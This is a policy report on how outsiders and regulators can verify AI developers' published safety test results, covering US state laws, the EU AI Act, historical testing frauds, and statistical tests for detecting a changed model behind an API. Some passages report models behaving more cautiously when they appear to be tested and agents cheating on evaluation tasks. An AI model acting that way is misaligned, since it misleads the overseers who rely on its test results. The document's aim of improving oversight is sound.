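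OpenAI had less to gain from a false Critical rating than a company has from a false report that its model is safe. A Critical rating restricts who can use the model's full abilities, although the company might also benefit from a reputation for building something so powerful. A finding that a model is below a threshold lets the company go ahead with fewer restrictions. Ordinary mistakes, such as a broken tool or a token budget that is too small, also tend to make a model look less capable than it is. Outsiders with limited time therefore have good reason to check "below threshold" findings first, though this isn't evidence that anything went wrong with Opus 5.5.

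Confirming the underlying scores wouldn't always confirm the decision. Reed and colleagues report that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for its internal use and that Anthropic publishes a threshold for many individual tests. They wanted companies to explain how the results would combine into a higher or lower rating, though they accept that there are good reasons for a more holistic judgement while the science is young. But if the developer weighs ten results without a stated rule, an auditor could verify all ten and still not know whether the rating followed from them.

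The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a comparison of AI companies by an advocacy group, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. If a framework doesn't specify who decides, it's hard to find out later who saw the test records and who saw only the summary.

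### What happens after an outside finding

Readers would have some protection against a wrong internal result if companies visibly acted on what outsiders found. Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for such responses in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a study the Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings. They classed 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

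Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

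The 86% figure measures what companies disclose. A company may have fixed the problem and not mentioned it, or credited its own testers, and the study would count either as no response. The study therefore concludes only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. The sample may also make the companies look better than they are, because it contains only findings that somebody could publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that an exit clause in an agreement with evaluators could make developers more willing to take part, but would also let them keep adverse findings from the public.

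Even if an unannounced fix works, customers can't tell whether the outside team's report still applies, and the developer can't get credit for the fix. A public note such as "changed on 12 June in response to this report" would help both, and a second test by the outside team would help more.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes making such follow-up routine. A company would document each correction and the reasons for it. The outside body would then retest the system in the settings where people use it, including for new faults caused by the correction. The company and a public oversight body would receive the full report and record.

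### What New York and California require

New York's and Illinois's laws apply mainly to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ operations. They address *catastrophic risk*, roughly the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. A false score on the 100 dangerous tasks could clearly matter under these laws, but a false refusal rate for everyday harmful requests might not.

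California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment rewriting it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

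The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must publish them by the time it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Including the summaries in a model card satisfies the requirement.

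The documents that developers must send to New York's new oversight office don't have to include test records. The office will receive a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models the developer uses internally. It will also receive reports of critical safety incidents and a disclosure statement with the developer's owners, addresses and contacts. If Model X's developer discovers in May that the 12 it reported came from the wrong checkpoint, the error doesn't count as a critical safety incident, because the definition covers injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, but not mistaken reports.

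An earlier version of the bill would have made runs much easier to check, through two duties that the final law lacks. Print 6953-A of the New York State Senate required developers to record information about the specific tests and results behind any assessment, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and to keep it for as long as the model was deployed plus five years. It also provided for an annual independent audit. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed the audit in an amendment before the law was final.

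The replication record wouldn't necessarily have proved that a run took place, because a developer could have complied by keeping the tasks, settings, scoring guide and results without the transcripts. But the record would have made it much harder to publish an unsupported number, and an investigator could have compared it with the model card years later.

The rule that remains requires a developer that redacts part of a published document to describe and justify the redaction and keep the hidden text for five years. This would preserve the names of the 100 tasks if the developer had included them in the card and then redacted them. The rule doesn't apply to the transcripts, because they were never in the card. New York's office can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, so it could restore some of what the legislature removed.

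The laws also largely let developers decide whether a model is still the one that was tested. Each company's framework must explain how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so the developer of Model X could decide that loosening a filter doesn't count. Nothing in the New York text requires the tested checkpoint to be the released one. Ristea and Mavroudis argue that current regulation assumes a model's name always refers to the same system, which isn't true of hosted models. They give the example of xAI's Grok, which reportedly generated sexualised images of minors in late 2025. The European Commission and a group of US state attorneys general took action, but it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

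### Audits in Illinois and auditors in California

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking.

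Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a move from requiring companies to document their risk management to requiring them to demonstrate that it works. Whether that extends to individual test runs depends on how auditors interpret their task. They have to assess compliance with the section of the act that covers the framework, the transparency report and the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could reasonably conclude that checking compliance with the ban means comparing some published scores with the logs. Another might only read the company's procedures and interview the staff responsible, and both could report that the developer had "substantially complied".

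Readers should be able to tell which kind of audit they are looking at, because the auditor's report must describe its methods and the kind of information reviewed, and the developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. Illinois also requires the published risk summaries to be machine-readable, explicitly to help verify claims about models. This would make it easy to run the consistency check on possible scores across hundreds of results.

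The Illinois act requires developers to keep the audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, but its section on frameworks and audits doesn't require them to keep the test records an auditor would want to see. If a developer tests a model in February and deletes the transcripts in June, an auditor who arrives in November can't check the score.

California's two newer laws deal with the auditors. SB 813, which the governor approved in September 2026, creates a state designation for *independent verification organisations*. The chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements and criteria. The agency must also write suspension procedures that take account of misrepresentations in audit reports and failures to maintain adequate documentation. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill,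 calls the scheme voluntary, and the text confirms that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. Developers may still want an audit, because a court can treat one done under the state's standards as relevant, though not conclusive, when someone claims that an AI system harmed them.

From January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who conducts an audit needed for compliance with state law to join a public register. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest and sign a dated statement that they followed the law's rules. They can't take a job with a company while auditing it, and members of the public can report misconduct. The signature makes a named person answerable for the audit, but it is evidence that they compared a published score with a log only if the audit's scope included that comparison.

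### The European Union and the White House accord

Of the laws discussed here, only the EU's AI Act lets officials test a model themselves. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and to document adversarial testing. Article 91 lets the European Commission request this documentation and further information. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Commission can carry out these evaluations when the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. It gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026.

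The Commission could run the 100 tasks again under Article 92 to get fresh evidence about Model X's abilities. But it would have to request the logs under Article 91 to find out whether the original run produced a result of 12.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each covered model. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. Signatories also agree to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years. No US law described here requires developers to send raw outputs to the regulator.

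Five samples are a modest check. If a developer had marked 10% of the answers wrongly, five random samples would include at least one wrongly marked answer 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). The developer also draws the samples, so the office has to trust that they are random. The samples are better at exposing a run that never took place, because someone would have to write five believable transcripts, and more if the office asked.

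The United States has no comparable federal duty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court, so a company that published a false result wouldn't face a penalty under it. An auditor appointed under the accord could still be useful if a company gave it the test logs.

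### The rules compared

| Law and status in December 2026 | What goes to the authorities | Test records to be kept | Who may rerun tests | Must the tested version match the released one? | Maximum penalty for a false statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice; enforceable since August 2026 | Model reports with sample outputs, from signatories; documents on request | Description of evaluations and results, ten years under the Code | The Commission or its experts | No explicit hash or checkpoint match | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading answers to a request |
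| California SB 53; in force | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Redacted text only, five years | Nobody by right | No; new report after substantial modification | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act; starts January 2027 | As in California, plus a disclosure statement | Redacted text only, five years | Nobody by right | No; new report after substantial modification | $1 million, then $3 million |
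| Illinois SB 315; starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | As in New York, plus the redacted audit report | Redacted text, five years; audit report, deployment plus five years | Nobody by right; the auditor can read necessary materials | No; new report after substantial modification | $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405; signed, phased in from 2027 to 2029 | Information about the auditors and their methods | Redacted parts of verification organisations' own reports, five years | An outside organisation, if the developer agrees | No | For auditors, loss of designation or registration |

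Carahsoft, which supplies technology to governments, describes the Illinois penalties in a policy summary and says that only the state's attorney general can enforce them. New York's attorney general has the same role. The earlier New York bill would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

### Why a penalty doesn't detect a false report

All three state transparency laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which is their most direct protection against an invented score. But an attorney general can act on such a statement only after someone notices it.

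If Model X's developer never ran the 100 tasks on the final version and copied the score of 12 from an older model, the model card would still look normal. Outsiders don't have the tasks, the state has only the published summary, and a competitor that suspects the score is too low can't test the version that has no safeguards. An employee might report the false score, but otherwise it could easily go undetected for as long as the product exists. If the attorney general investigated, the state would need records to prove its case, and the developer might have lawfully deleted them.

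The ban also distinguishes between causes of a false report. It clearly covers fabrication. It might cover selective reporting, because publishing the lowest of ten dangerous-capability scores could mislead readers even though the score is genuine. The earlier New York bill would have covered selective reporting more clearly, since it prohibited misleading "omissions" as well as statements. Honest errors usually go unpunished, because New York and Illinois exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. A score that became outdated after a routine update was true when the developer published it.

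The exemption for honest errors is sensible. Without it, developers would have a strong reason to publish as little as possible, and companies that corrected their own model cards would be supplying evidence against themselves. But it means the law does little about honest errors, which are probably the most common cause of wrong results, so somebody has to find them by checking the records.

How well a fine deters deliberate false reporting depends on its size and the chance of being caught. With a 5% chance of detection, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $50,000, which is very little if the false score lets a large company launch a month earlier. Under the EU's rules, a company with €30 billion in turnover that gave the Commission false information could be fined up to €900 million, for an expected cost of up to €45 million at the same odds. Reputational damage and lawsuits would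 add to both figures, but they also depend on the falsehood being discovered.

Legislators can raise the expected fine for publishing a false score by increasing either the penalty or the chance of detection. If Illinois auditors compared a random sample of published scores with the original logs, and this raised the chance of catching a false score from 5% to 50%, the expected fine would be ten times higher with no change in the penalty. The comparison would also find honest errors, which a larger fine would not.

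## How much unverified runs matter

Comparing published scores with the original logs would catch more false results, but it takes time and money. The case for doing it depends on how often results are wrong and how much harm the wrong ones cause. It has four premises:

- Companies and governments base consequential decisions on reported runs.
- Some of the reports are wrong.
- Present checks would not reliably reveal the errors.
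- Checking costs less than the errors it would prevent.

### Decisions that depend on test results

OpenAI's launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026 shows how a test can affect a release. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in its safety report that extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI concluded that the model lacked this autonomy and didn't need the safeguards. A watchdog group claimed the company had broken California's AI safety law, and OpenAI defended its decision.

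OpenAI based its conclusion on "proxy evaluations", which its own experts then confirmed. A wrong score could have contributed to a wrong decision, but the experts might have noticed that it didn't fit what they knew about the model. Test results influence important decisions but rarely settle them alone, and many published scores don't affect any decision.

### Errors are known, fabrication is not

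Some reports of AI test results are wrong. Developers have corrected published scores and discovered months later that tests were misconfigured, and companies have advertised results from models other than the ones they released. Nobody knows how common such errors are, because nobody has checked a random sample.

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a leading AI developer fabricating a safety result. The closest admission concerns selective reporting of capability scores. Yann LeCun, then leaving his job as Meta's chief AI scientist, said of Llama 4 that the "results were fudged a little bit", as The Decoder reports. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

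Ayag's *GPT-4o launched with rushed safety tests, OpenAI employees say* summarises a 2024 Washington Post report in which three anonymous employees said OpenAI had hurried its safety tests to meet a launch date. The company replied that it "didn't cut corners". Rushed staff make more mistakes, but the employees didn't allege that anyone had invented results.

It is hard to say how much the absence of known cases shows, because few people could find one. Suppose developers had fabricated ten safety results, each with an independent 5% chance of becoming public. The chance that none had become public would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each result had a 50% chance of becoming public, that figure would be about 0.1%. With a 5% chance for each result, developers would have to have fabricated 59 results before the chance that none had become public fell below 5%.

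The true chance of exposure may well be higher than 5%, since AI companies have many employees who leave and criticise them in public. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that one of them, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 because he thought the company's culture was too risky. His role made him unusually well placed to know about any fabrication. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by the commentator thezvi, quotes his essay at length, including his statement that he oversaw the reports on 12 major launches. In the quoted passages, he criticises OpenAI's pace and its lack of staff with safety experience from other industries, but he doesn't accuse anyone of inventing results. This is only modest evidence against fabrication at OpenAI, because he might not have known about it or might not have been free to discuss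 it.

Widespread fabrication therefore seems unlikely, but a few cases could easily have escaped notice. Checks would be useful even if there were no such cases, because honest errors and outdated results can also mislead people.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

The history of chemical testing shows how long invented results can go unnoticed. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested chemicals on animals for manufacturers, which gave the reports to regulators as evidence of safety. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT did about 22,000 toxicology studies and 35% to 40% of all tests in private US laboratories. Both historians have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, but they draw on internal documents and sworn testimony.

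In IBT's two-year rat studies of PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, staff did not record body weights for some periods. A laboratory assistant testified that he watched the head of the toxicology laboratory make up the missing numbers. Staff also replaced dead animals with live ones without saying so. In another study, of an antibacterial soap ingredient, prosecutors alleged that the report gave a duration of 24 months although many animals had taken part for much less time, and that it greatly understated how many had died.

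The indictment dated the scheme from 1970 to 1977. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found inconsistent data in one study in 1976, and papers reprinted by the US Senate record an inspection of the laboratory that April. Until then, regulators relied on the reports. Someone who asked in 1975 whether any large laboratory had fabricated safety studies might have heard that there were no known cases. RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*, a training course on laboratory quality, says that a wider FDA survey showed other companies besides IBT were involved.

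The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then reviewed the IBT studies behind pesticide approvals, starting with what this report calls an execution check. A page from the EPA review describes a "validation review", which checked whether the raw data supported the final report. Only studies that passed, or were at least reliable enough to supplement other data, were then reviewed separately against the agency's guidelines.

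By 1983 the EPA had classed 74% of 801 studies as invalid. *"Poison Papers" Snapshot*, an advocacy article (Common Dreams, 2017), puts the share at over 90%. Neither figure measures how many studies were fabricated, because the EPA also counted a study as invalid if the manufacturer chose not to audit it. In October 1983 a federal judge convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and lying to the government, according to an EPA press release (1983).

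### What Good Laboratory Practice requires

The FDA responded to its inspections by issuing *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (21 CFR Part 58) in December 1978. These rules, which took effect the following June, make it much easier to find out whether a study took place as reported. The EPA announced similar standards in November 1983.

| What Part 58 requires | What it could have exposed at IBT | A counterpart for AI tests |
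|---|---|---|
| Staff record raw data promptly, with a date and signature, and leave the original entry readable when they correct it | Body weights with no original entry | Transcripts and logs that nobody can overwrite unnoticed |
| A quality assurance unit keeps a master schedule of every study | Studies that Monsanto had IBT repeat in the hope of better results | A numbered list of every run |
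| The unit inspects studies in progress and compares the final report with the raw data | A "24-month" study in which many animals spent less time | Staff outside the testing team compare the model card with the logs |
| The laboratory lets FDA inspectors in and lets them copy study records | Missing data and unrecorded deaths | An auditor or regulator with a right to read the logs |

Raw data includes the original worksheets and notes needed to reconstruct the study. The quality assurance unit must be independent of the people running the study, but it is part of the laboratory. Inspectors have no routine right to see the problems the unit reported to management. The inspection rule is stronger because the FDA won't consider a study in support of a product if the laboratory refuses to admit FDA inspectors.

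That sanction has no close equivalent for AI in the United States, where developers don't need a regulator's approval to release a model. AI tests are also easier to check than a two-year rat study, because someone with the right access can often rerun them in hours or days. The IBT case is therefore strong evidence that readers of a report can miss fabrication for years, but weaker evidence that AI needs the same kind of paperwork.

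### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's tests took place as reported, and the results still misled regulators. In a *type test*, a manufacturer runs a representative car through a set pattern of speeds on laboratory rollers. Approval then covers every car of that type.

On 18 September 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had installed software in about 482,000 US diesel cars to detect emissions tests. The software used signals such as steering position, speed and air pressure. It turned the full emissions controls on only during a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. In January 2017 the US Justice Department announced that Volkswagen had agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

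Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring cars' emissions on public roads with portable equipment. They reported in 2014 that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, though both passed in the laboratory. Checking every entry in the laboratory records would have revealed nothing wrong. The case therefore supports testing released systems in ordinary use more than checking the logs of past tests.

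Regulators now do more of this. Since September 2017, new types of car in the European Union have had to pass an on-road test as well as the laboratory one, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to pass by tuning a car to a known sequence of speeds. Production checks compare newly built cars with the approved type, and in-service checks test cars that customers have been driving. EU rules also require each country to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, so manufacturers have to expect that their cars may be checked again after approval.

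A language model can also behave differently when it appears that it is being tested. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory. The researchers kept the tasks the same but changed who the model was told it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when told they were talking to employees of AI companies. This can happen without developers intending it, whereas Volkswagen installed its software deliberately. Maurice Chiodo, an AI auditor, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking".

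The comparison with cars fails in other ways. A tester can rent a car and measure its exhaust without telling the manufacturer, but a hosted model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can see which account sent each request. Testers with only public access also can't repeat a dangerous-capability test that was run on a version without safeguards. Testers can compare a car's emissions with a legal limit, but two refusal rates may differ only because the testers used different requests.

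### When a check is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a published result is materially wrong, *q* the chance that a check catches the error, *L* the average loss from an uncaught error and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth running if *pqL* > *c*.

Suppose it costs $10,000 to compare one score with its logs, and the comparison catches half of all errors. If 2% of results are wrong, the average error has to cause more than $1 million in losses to justify the check. If only 0.1% are wrong, the figure rises to $20 million. These numbers are invented, since nobody has measured *p*, the share of results that are wrong, but they illustrate how much *p* affects whether a check is worthwhile.

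*L* is just as uncertain. A score that wrongly puts a model below a danger threshold causes serious harm only if the model is dangerous, someone misuses it and the other safeguards fail. Most wrong scores would therefore do little damage, but a very small number could do a lot. It is probably worth checking the few results that determine whether a model needs extra safeguards, but it may not be worth checking every score in a model card.

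Discovering misreported tests late also causes harm. According to the EPA press release, many products registered on the basis of IBT's data needed lengthy retesting. The agency had stopped approving some pesticide applications during part of its review. Rosner and Markowitz report that Monsanto still cited IBT's PCB studies in safety documents in 1983 and 1985, years after IBT's president had told the company he guessed the problems amounted to fraud. But the IBT and Volkswagen cases are famous because they were so serious, so we can't use them to estimate the average harm from a misreported test.

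### Objections

*Bad tests are a bigger problem than misreported ones.* OpenAI told Fortune that it had no definitive way to assess long-range autonomy and was using proxy tests while it developed better ones. Even perfect logs of the GPT-5.3-Codex tests wouldn't have shown whether the proxies measured long-range autonomy. And if a model is more cautious with people it takes for testers, perfect logs of its tests won't show how it behaves with other users.

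This objection is often right about priorities. If a developer had to choose between improving a poor test and proving that it had run the poor test, improving it would usually do more good. But developers can normally do both, because comparing a score with existing logs takes far less work than inventing a better measure of autonomy. And a better test doesn't help if its published score came from the wrong model. Logs also help people find bad tests. METR's reviewers, for example, read transcripts and found successes that came from cheating.

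Legal liability and whistleblowers probably already deter some fraud. An employee who fabricated a score would risk prosecution and have to trust every colleague who knew to keep quiet. State laws now penalise false statements about catastrophic risk.

IBT's staff faced similar risks. The 1981 indictment in *United States of America vs. Joseph C. Calandra*, in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, relied on general laws against fraud and false statements that predated the scheme. Employees also knew about the problems. One toxicologist wrote to colleagues in 1972 that much of the data was "fudged" or carelessly collected, but the government didn't start investigating until four years later.

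Non-disclosure agreements and the risk of losing company shares also give AI employees reason to stay quiet, according to Cortese, Hong and Lin (2025) in *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers*. Protection has since improved in some places. California's SB 53 protects certain safety employees who report serious dangers, and METR notes that the EU's Code of Practice also covers whistleblower protection. The recent dismissals at OpenAI, whatever the reason for them, may still discourage people from speaking to outsiders. Even perfect protection wouldn't reveal an honest error, because nobody would know there was anything to report.

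*Models change too often for a verified run to stay relevant.* Brundage and colleagues accept that an audit's conclusions may become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". A certificate for a system that has since changed may be worse than no certificate.

One proposal is to report each finding with the conditions under which it holds and have it expire automatically when one of them changes. Occasional deep reviews would be combined with automated monitoring of the parts that change quickly. Some results, such as tests of the bare weights, stay relevant for longer, and a release decision depends on the model at one particular time. But a slow manual audit of a chat product that changes every week yields little for the effort, so execution checks for such products will have to be mostly automatic.

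*A certificate may create false confidence.* People could read "verified" as "safe", and customers might then do less of their own testing. ENSSER, a network of scientists critical of industry-sponsored testing, writes that the laboratory rules known as Good Laboratory Practice don't guarantee a study's scientific quality. It also cites a second laboratory fraud, at Craven Labs in the 1990s, after the FDA and EPA had both adopted their rules. Krywko writes that there is still no standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves. A lawyer he interviewed fears that evaluators who work inside a company will absorb its culture.

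A narrow certificate would reduce the danger. It could read, "We compared the published score with all 500 transcripts and found that they matched. We didn't assess the quality of the test or whether the public product uses the same model." Some readers would still notice only the word "verified", so a certificate is most useful to regulators and professional buyers, who are more likely to read what it covers. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that supervises the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation.

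*Small evaluators can't afford verification.* A $20,000 verification bill means little to a company with $500 million in revenue, but it would use up a fifth of a $100,000 academic grant. If governments and journals accepted only verified results, some small groups might stop testing models. That would be a loss, since academics and nonprofits publish many of the adverse findings that developers might prefer not to publicise.

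The burden of proof can depend on what the result is for and whether others can repeat the test. A developer that uses a private test to justify releasing a powerful model should provide strong evidence that the run took place. A student who publishes the questions and tests a downloadable model may need only to save the logs and identify the exact model, because other people can repeat the work. Small groups with secret test items would still be at a disadvantage unless a government or funder paid for the check.

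### What would change the balance

The most useful missing number is how often published results are wrong. To estimate it, an auditor could draw a random sample of 100 results from recent model cards, compare each score with its logs, and rerun the tests where the original model is still available. The auditor would need to choose the results without the developer's help and count missing logs separately from wrong scores.

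If all 100 results were right, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such results were wrong. If ten were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 5% and 18%. Under the earlier assumptions about cost and detection, a 10% error rate would justify a check if the average error caused more than $200,000 in losses.

The kind of error would matter as much as the number. Even two scores copied from older models would be a reason to check every result that decides a release, while ten rounding mistakes would only call for better proofreading. If the auditor found hardly any errors that could have changed a decision, developers would do better to spend the money improving their tests.

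## Detecting a changed model through its public interface

Comparing a published score with its logs requires the developer's cooperation, but an outsider with only an ordinary account can test whether customers get the model that was evaluated. Model names and OpenAI's fingerprint field can't settle this. The outsider collects answers from the evaluated model, later sends the same kind of requests to the public endpoint, and uses a statistical test to judge whether both sets of answers could have come from the same system. This doesn't show that the original evaluation took place.

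### The hypothesis and the two errors

Let *P*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the tested system gives answer *y* to request *x*, and let *Q*(*y* | *x*) be the same probability for the public endpoint. The *null hypothesis* is that *P*(*y* | *x*) = *Q*(*y* | *x*) for every request in the test. The auditor rejects it if the observed difference in answers would be too unlikely for an unchanged system.

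A false alarm occurs when the auditor rejects the null hypothesis even though the system has not changed. The auditor sets the false alarm rate, usually at 5%. A miss occurs when the system has changed but the auditor does not reject the null hypothesis. The *power* of a test is its chance of detecting a given change, so a test with 80% power misses that change 20% of the time.

The simplest comparison for Model X uses only the refusal rate. If the tested version refuses a share *p*₁ of requests and the public version a share *p*₂, the number of requests the auditor must send to each version is approximately

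*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *z*₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test (one that can detect either a rise or a fall), and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. To tell 98% from 95%, the auditor needs about 585 requests to each version. The original 500 requests would give about 74% power.

A change that affects only some of the traffic is much harder to detect. If a fifth of requests go to the changed model, the public refusal rate is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 95%, or 97.4%. The difference is only 0.6 points, so the auditor needs about 9,800 requests to each version. Partial changes do happen. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went undetected for weeks.

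A small sample from the tested version can also limit detection. If the developer has withdrawn that version and the auditor kept only 500 of its answers, the same formula gives about a 16% chance of noticing a 0.6-point fall, even with unlimited requests to the public endpoint. Evaluators who expect to check a model later should therefore collect more answers than the original score requires.

Frequent checks also raise the risk of false alarms. An auditor who tests an unchanged model every week at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). A stricter level or a second test after each alarm would reduce that chance, but both require more requests.

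### Comparing whole answers

A refusal rate discards most of what the answers contain. Two versions can both refuse 98% of requests while failing on different ones. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared the text itself. Their preferred test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same *token*, a word or piece of a word. It then combines three averages:

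*D* = (agreement within the old sample) + (agreement within the new sample) − 2 × (agreement between the samples)

If the model hasn't changed, answers from different samples should agree about as often as answers from the same sample, so *D* should be near zero. To find out how large *D* could be by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two samples many times and recalculate *D* each time.

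Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models from the Llama and Mistral families, using 25 prompts, an average of ten answers to each, and a 5% false-alarm rate. The median power was 77.4% across several kinds of quantization and a watermark (a statistical pattern that a provider adds to the text). They also trained a Llama model further on code and compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with the original model's. After only 42 training steps, the test caught the change more than half the time. This suggests that further training on one subject can leave traces in answers about another, which is encouraging for auditors.

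In summer 2024, "Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints, run by nine companies and serving four Llama models, at a 1% false-alarm rate. Eleven gave answers that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Each audit cost less than $1. Percy Liang, a co-author, is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that the company didn't see the results before publication. The findings are now mainly of historical interest, since providers have had two years to change their systems.

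Cai and colleagues found the same test much weaker when a provider mixed answers from two models. When a quantized copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model supplied a fifth of the answers, the test detected the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when the quantized copy supplied every answer. Gao and colleagues had found the test strong against the same type of quantization, so its power seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

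Benchmark scores didn't help much in detecting the change either. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, Llama 3 70B averaged 78.2% and a quantized copy averaged 77.8%. An auditor who ran the benchmark once would have little reason to suspect a change.

### Catching a different model under the same name

Much of this research concerns companies that resell access to other developers' models and might secretly substitute a cheaper one. One approach, *fingerprinting*, tries to identify the model behind an endpoint from its answers. LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool from 2025, sends eight handwritten prompts and uses a classifier to match the answers to a list of known models. Chauvin and colleagues note that LLMmap's designers wanted it to keep recognising a model after minor changes. It could therefore still identify a model correctly after an update that lowered the model's refusal rate.

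*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes IRIS, a method that prompts models for random digits or coin flips. Language models are poor at answering randomly, and each has its own biases, such as starting with a particular digit more often. A classifier trained on labelled samples scores how unusual each new answer would be for the claimed model.

The researchers tested IRIS on 17 models by mixing one model's answers with another's. When 30% of the answers came from the wrong model, IRIS detected the mixture with 80 requests 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. It also estimated the share of substituted answers to within about four percentage points. But the detection figures cover only the 218 of 272 model pairs that passed a preliminary check for a large enough difference. Many of the 54 excluded pairs were close relatives, such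 as different sizes of Qwen3. An updated Model X would probably resemble its predecessor more closely than the models in most of the 218 pairs resembled each other.

IRIS can detect a mixture with far fewer requests than a refusal-rate test because some answers are almost unique to one model. If the substitute handled a fifth of the traffic and always gave an answer that the original never gives, eight requests would have an 83% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.8⁸). Refusals aren't distinctive because both versions of Model X refuse most requests.

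Another experiment used IRIS to check endpoints on which every answer came from a changed set-up.

| Change | Share of 80-request audits that IRIS flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Slightly different temperature | 8% |
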